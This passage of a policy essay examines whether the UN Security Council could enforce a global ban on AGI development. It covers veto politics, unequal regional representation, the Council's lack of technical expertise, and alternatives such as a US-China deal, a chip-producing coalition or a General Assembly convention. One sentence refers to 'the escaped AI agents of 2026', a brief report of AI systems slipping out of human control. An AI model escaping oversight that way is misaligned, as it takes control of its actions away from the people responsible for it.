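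When a veto blocks the Council, states can turn to the General Assembly. Under the 1950 Uniting for Peace procedure, the Assembly can meet at short notice and recommend collective action, including force. After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, 141 countries used an emergency session to demand that it withdraw, but it did not. The Assembly's recommendations can still give political cover to governments that want to impose their own sanctions. Baruch's December 1946 principles made some provision for a blocked Council. According to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, serious violations would go to the treaty's members, the Assembly and the Council, and a grave one might justify self-defence.

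These measures could make enforcement against most countries faster and more reliable, but they could not force the United States or China to obey. Those two countries would comply mainly because each expected the other to resume development if it caught them cheating.

### Who would be represented

The Council's membership is also unequal by region. The table uses the UN's regional groups and counts the United States with the Western states.

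| Region | UN members | Share of UN members | Council seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 28% | 3 | 20% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 28% | 3 | 20% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 17% | 2 | 13% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 12% | 2 | 13% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15% | 5 | 33% |

Regions differ more in their power on the Council than in their number of seats, because no African or Latin American country has a veto and China has the only one in Asia.

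Russia told the Council in September 2026 that Western members would try to impose their own approach to AI. RAPSI reports that Russia's deputy ambassador also complained of closed Western summits on military AI that left out most developing countries. This fear is exaggerated for a binding resolution, because the five Western members are four votes short of the nine needed to pass one, and Russia could veto it. Countries without a veto have better reason to worry, since the permanent members could agree on a text among themselves first, as they did with Resolution 1540.

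A ban would protect these countries as much as anyone. But the leading developers would write the rules, keep using their existing models and decide when development could resume. If they lifted the ban only for a joint project of their own, everyone else would depend on them for the most powerful technology in the world. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also asked the Council to keep AI's power from ending up with one company or country (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). A regime run by two or five governments would only partly meet that concern.

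Similar complaints have followed the NPT since it began. India refused to join and has called the treaty's division of countries "nuclear apartheid". Other states object that the five nuclear powers have not disarmed as promised. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Still, more than 180 countries without nuclear weapons have accepted the NPT's unequal terms, mostly because they are safer if their neighbours do the same. An AGI ban would be fairer than the NPT because it would also bind the states leading in AI, unless they were allowed to continue while others had to stop.

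Sharing the benefits of the AI that remains legal could make the bargain fairer. Article 7 of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* commits the parties to cooperate on measures to do this but leaves the details to later talks. Governments would want something firmer, such as a right to use existing models at a fixed price, or a monitored data centre in their region. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan proposed something similar for atomic energy, with plants spread across several countries so that no state would gain a great advantage if the system broke down.

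Spreading AI data centres around the world would carry more risk than spreading atomic plants. Baruch feared that a country that seized an atomic plant might have a bomb within a year. A country that seized a centre with 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's training cap in about three days. Access to existing models over the internet would be safer, but users would depend on a foreign supplier that could cut them off.

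Reforming the Council would address the complaint more directly but could make the veto problem worse. If each permanent member had an independent 80 per cent chance of letting a resolution on AGI pass, all five would do so about 33 per cent of the time. With six more permanent members, each with a veto, the figure would fall to about 9 per cent. Adding members without a veto would avoid this, but reform of any kind is slow. Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council, must ratify an amendment to the Charter, and states have enlarged the Council only once, from 11 members to 15 in 1965.

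Making the technical agency representative would be quicker than reforming the Council. Its board could reserve seats for every region, as the IAEA's does, and decide without vetoes. African, Asian and Latin American governments would have a say over thresholds and findings, even if the permanent members still controlled punishment.

### Whether the Council could do the work

Security Council Report concluded in March 2026 that the Council was "not yet wired for purpose" on new technology. It found that the Council had no body with enough technical expertise to analyse the risks as a whole. A cyberattack on a power grid, for example, might involve terrorism, sanctions and the protection of civilians, which the Council handles separately.

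The Council's members could agree on little in its first formal text devoted to technology, an October 2024 statement on scientific developments. Earlier drafts apparently encouraged the secretary-general to cover scientific advances in reports to the Council and mentioned expert advice, but negotiators removed both. They also removed a reference to anticipating the effects of new science and kept only a promise to take them into account.

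Some of this reluctance was about the Council's role. In a 2024 debate on cyber threats, Egypt said the Council should not act as "a legislative body" setting rules on matters that needed an inclusive process. Morocco was more open in September 2025, when it suggested an approach like Resolution 1540 for AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. That would be narrower than banning AGI for everyone.

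*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, published by the NYU Center on International Cooperation in September 2026, lists similar gaps. The Council has no regular access to AI experts, struggles to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI, and has barely considered when AI would count as a threat to the peace under Article 39. It deals best with identifiable states, but private companies build most AI. The centre thinks the Council mainly lacks political will. It recommends regular briefings and better use of existing panels, because a new Council body on AI would need a consensus that the permanent members do not have.

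Security Council Report suggests an informal expert group, which one or more members could set up without a vote, as the United Kingdom did in 2009 for the protection of civilians. Interested members can also issue joint statements, as four did in December 2025. Stimson Center sees these statements as a way to work on the subject without first settling the Council's jurisdiction. Both steps would help ambassadors understand a warning about AGI, but neither would give the Council anyone able to set a compute cap or inspect a data centre.

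Lack of expertise is a weaker objection to Council leadership than the veto, because the Council could rely on a technical agency. Its members do not need to understand training runs themselves, just as they do not need to understand uranium centrifuges. But the members would have to agree to create the agency, and governments have shown little interest in one. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, saw "no appetite" for anything as elaborate as an IAEA for AI. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention such an agency. The escaped AI agents of 2026 may have changed some minds, but no permanent member asked for an inspectorate with the power to enforce a ban.

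### The Council and its rivals

| | Reach | Speed | Enforcement | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council resolution | Every UN member | Weeks or months once the permanent members agree | Sanctions and force, subject to the veto | Nine members, with no veto |
| US-China agreement | The two leading developers | Possibly months | Each country watches the other and can retaliate | Two governments |
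| Coalition | Its members, and indirectly the countries that buy their chips | Months or years | Export controls and loss of access to computing | Each member |
| General Assembly convention | Every state that ratifies it | Usually years | Whatever the parties agree, but no power to authorise force | Each state that ratifies it |

A US-China agreement would need the fewest governments. If each had the same 80 per cent chance of agreeing as before, the chance of both agreeing would be 64 per cent, nearly twice the figure for five permanent members. MIRI expects the two countries to reach an agreement gradually. They would start by promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then tell each other about major training runs and jointly test ways of checking limits. Other countries would join once the agreement was in place. But the first version would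 leave out everyone else, and it could collapse in a crisis between its two members.

A coalition could begin without China. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea together control much of the supply of chips and the machines that make them, so they could put pressure on countries that hadn't joined. But if China stayed out, it would see the coalition as an extension of American export controls and have more reason to race. If China joined, the coalition would closely resemble the later stage of MIRI's plan.

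The General Assembly offers the fairest process. Guterres told the Council in November that the UN's Global Dialogue gives every country a voice in governing AI, according to Xinhua. But the Assembly is slow. It decided in 2019 to negotiate a cybercrime convention and adopted the text five years later. Security Council Report notes that 72 states signed the convention when it opened for signature in October 2025, but signing does not yet bind them. The Millennium Project (2026), which wants the Assembly to take up AGI, warns that many leading experts think AGI's gravest risks could arrive this decade. A convention that took as long as the cybercrime one would not be ready until about 2031.

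States could combine these routes. The United States and China could agree on limits first and invite the main chip-producing countries to join, while the Assembly worked on a convention with better terms for everyone else. The Council could then make the central rules binding on countries that stayed out. Russia could still veto the resolution or demand concessions for letting it pass. If Russia vetoed it, the coalition would have to rely on its control of chips, which would weaken as other countries learned to make their own.
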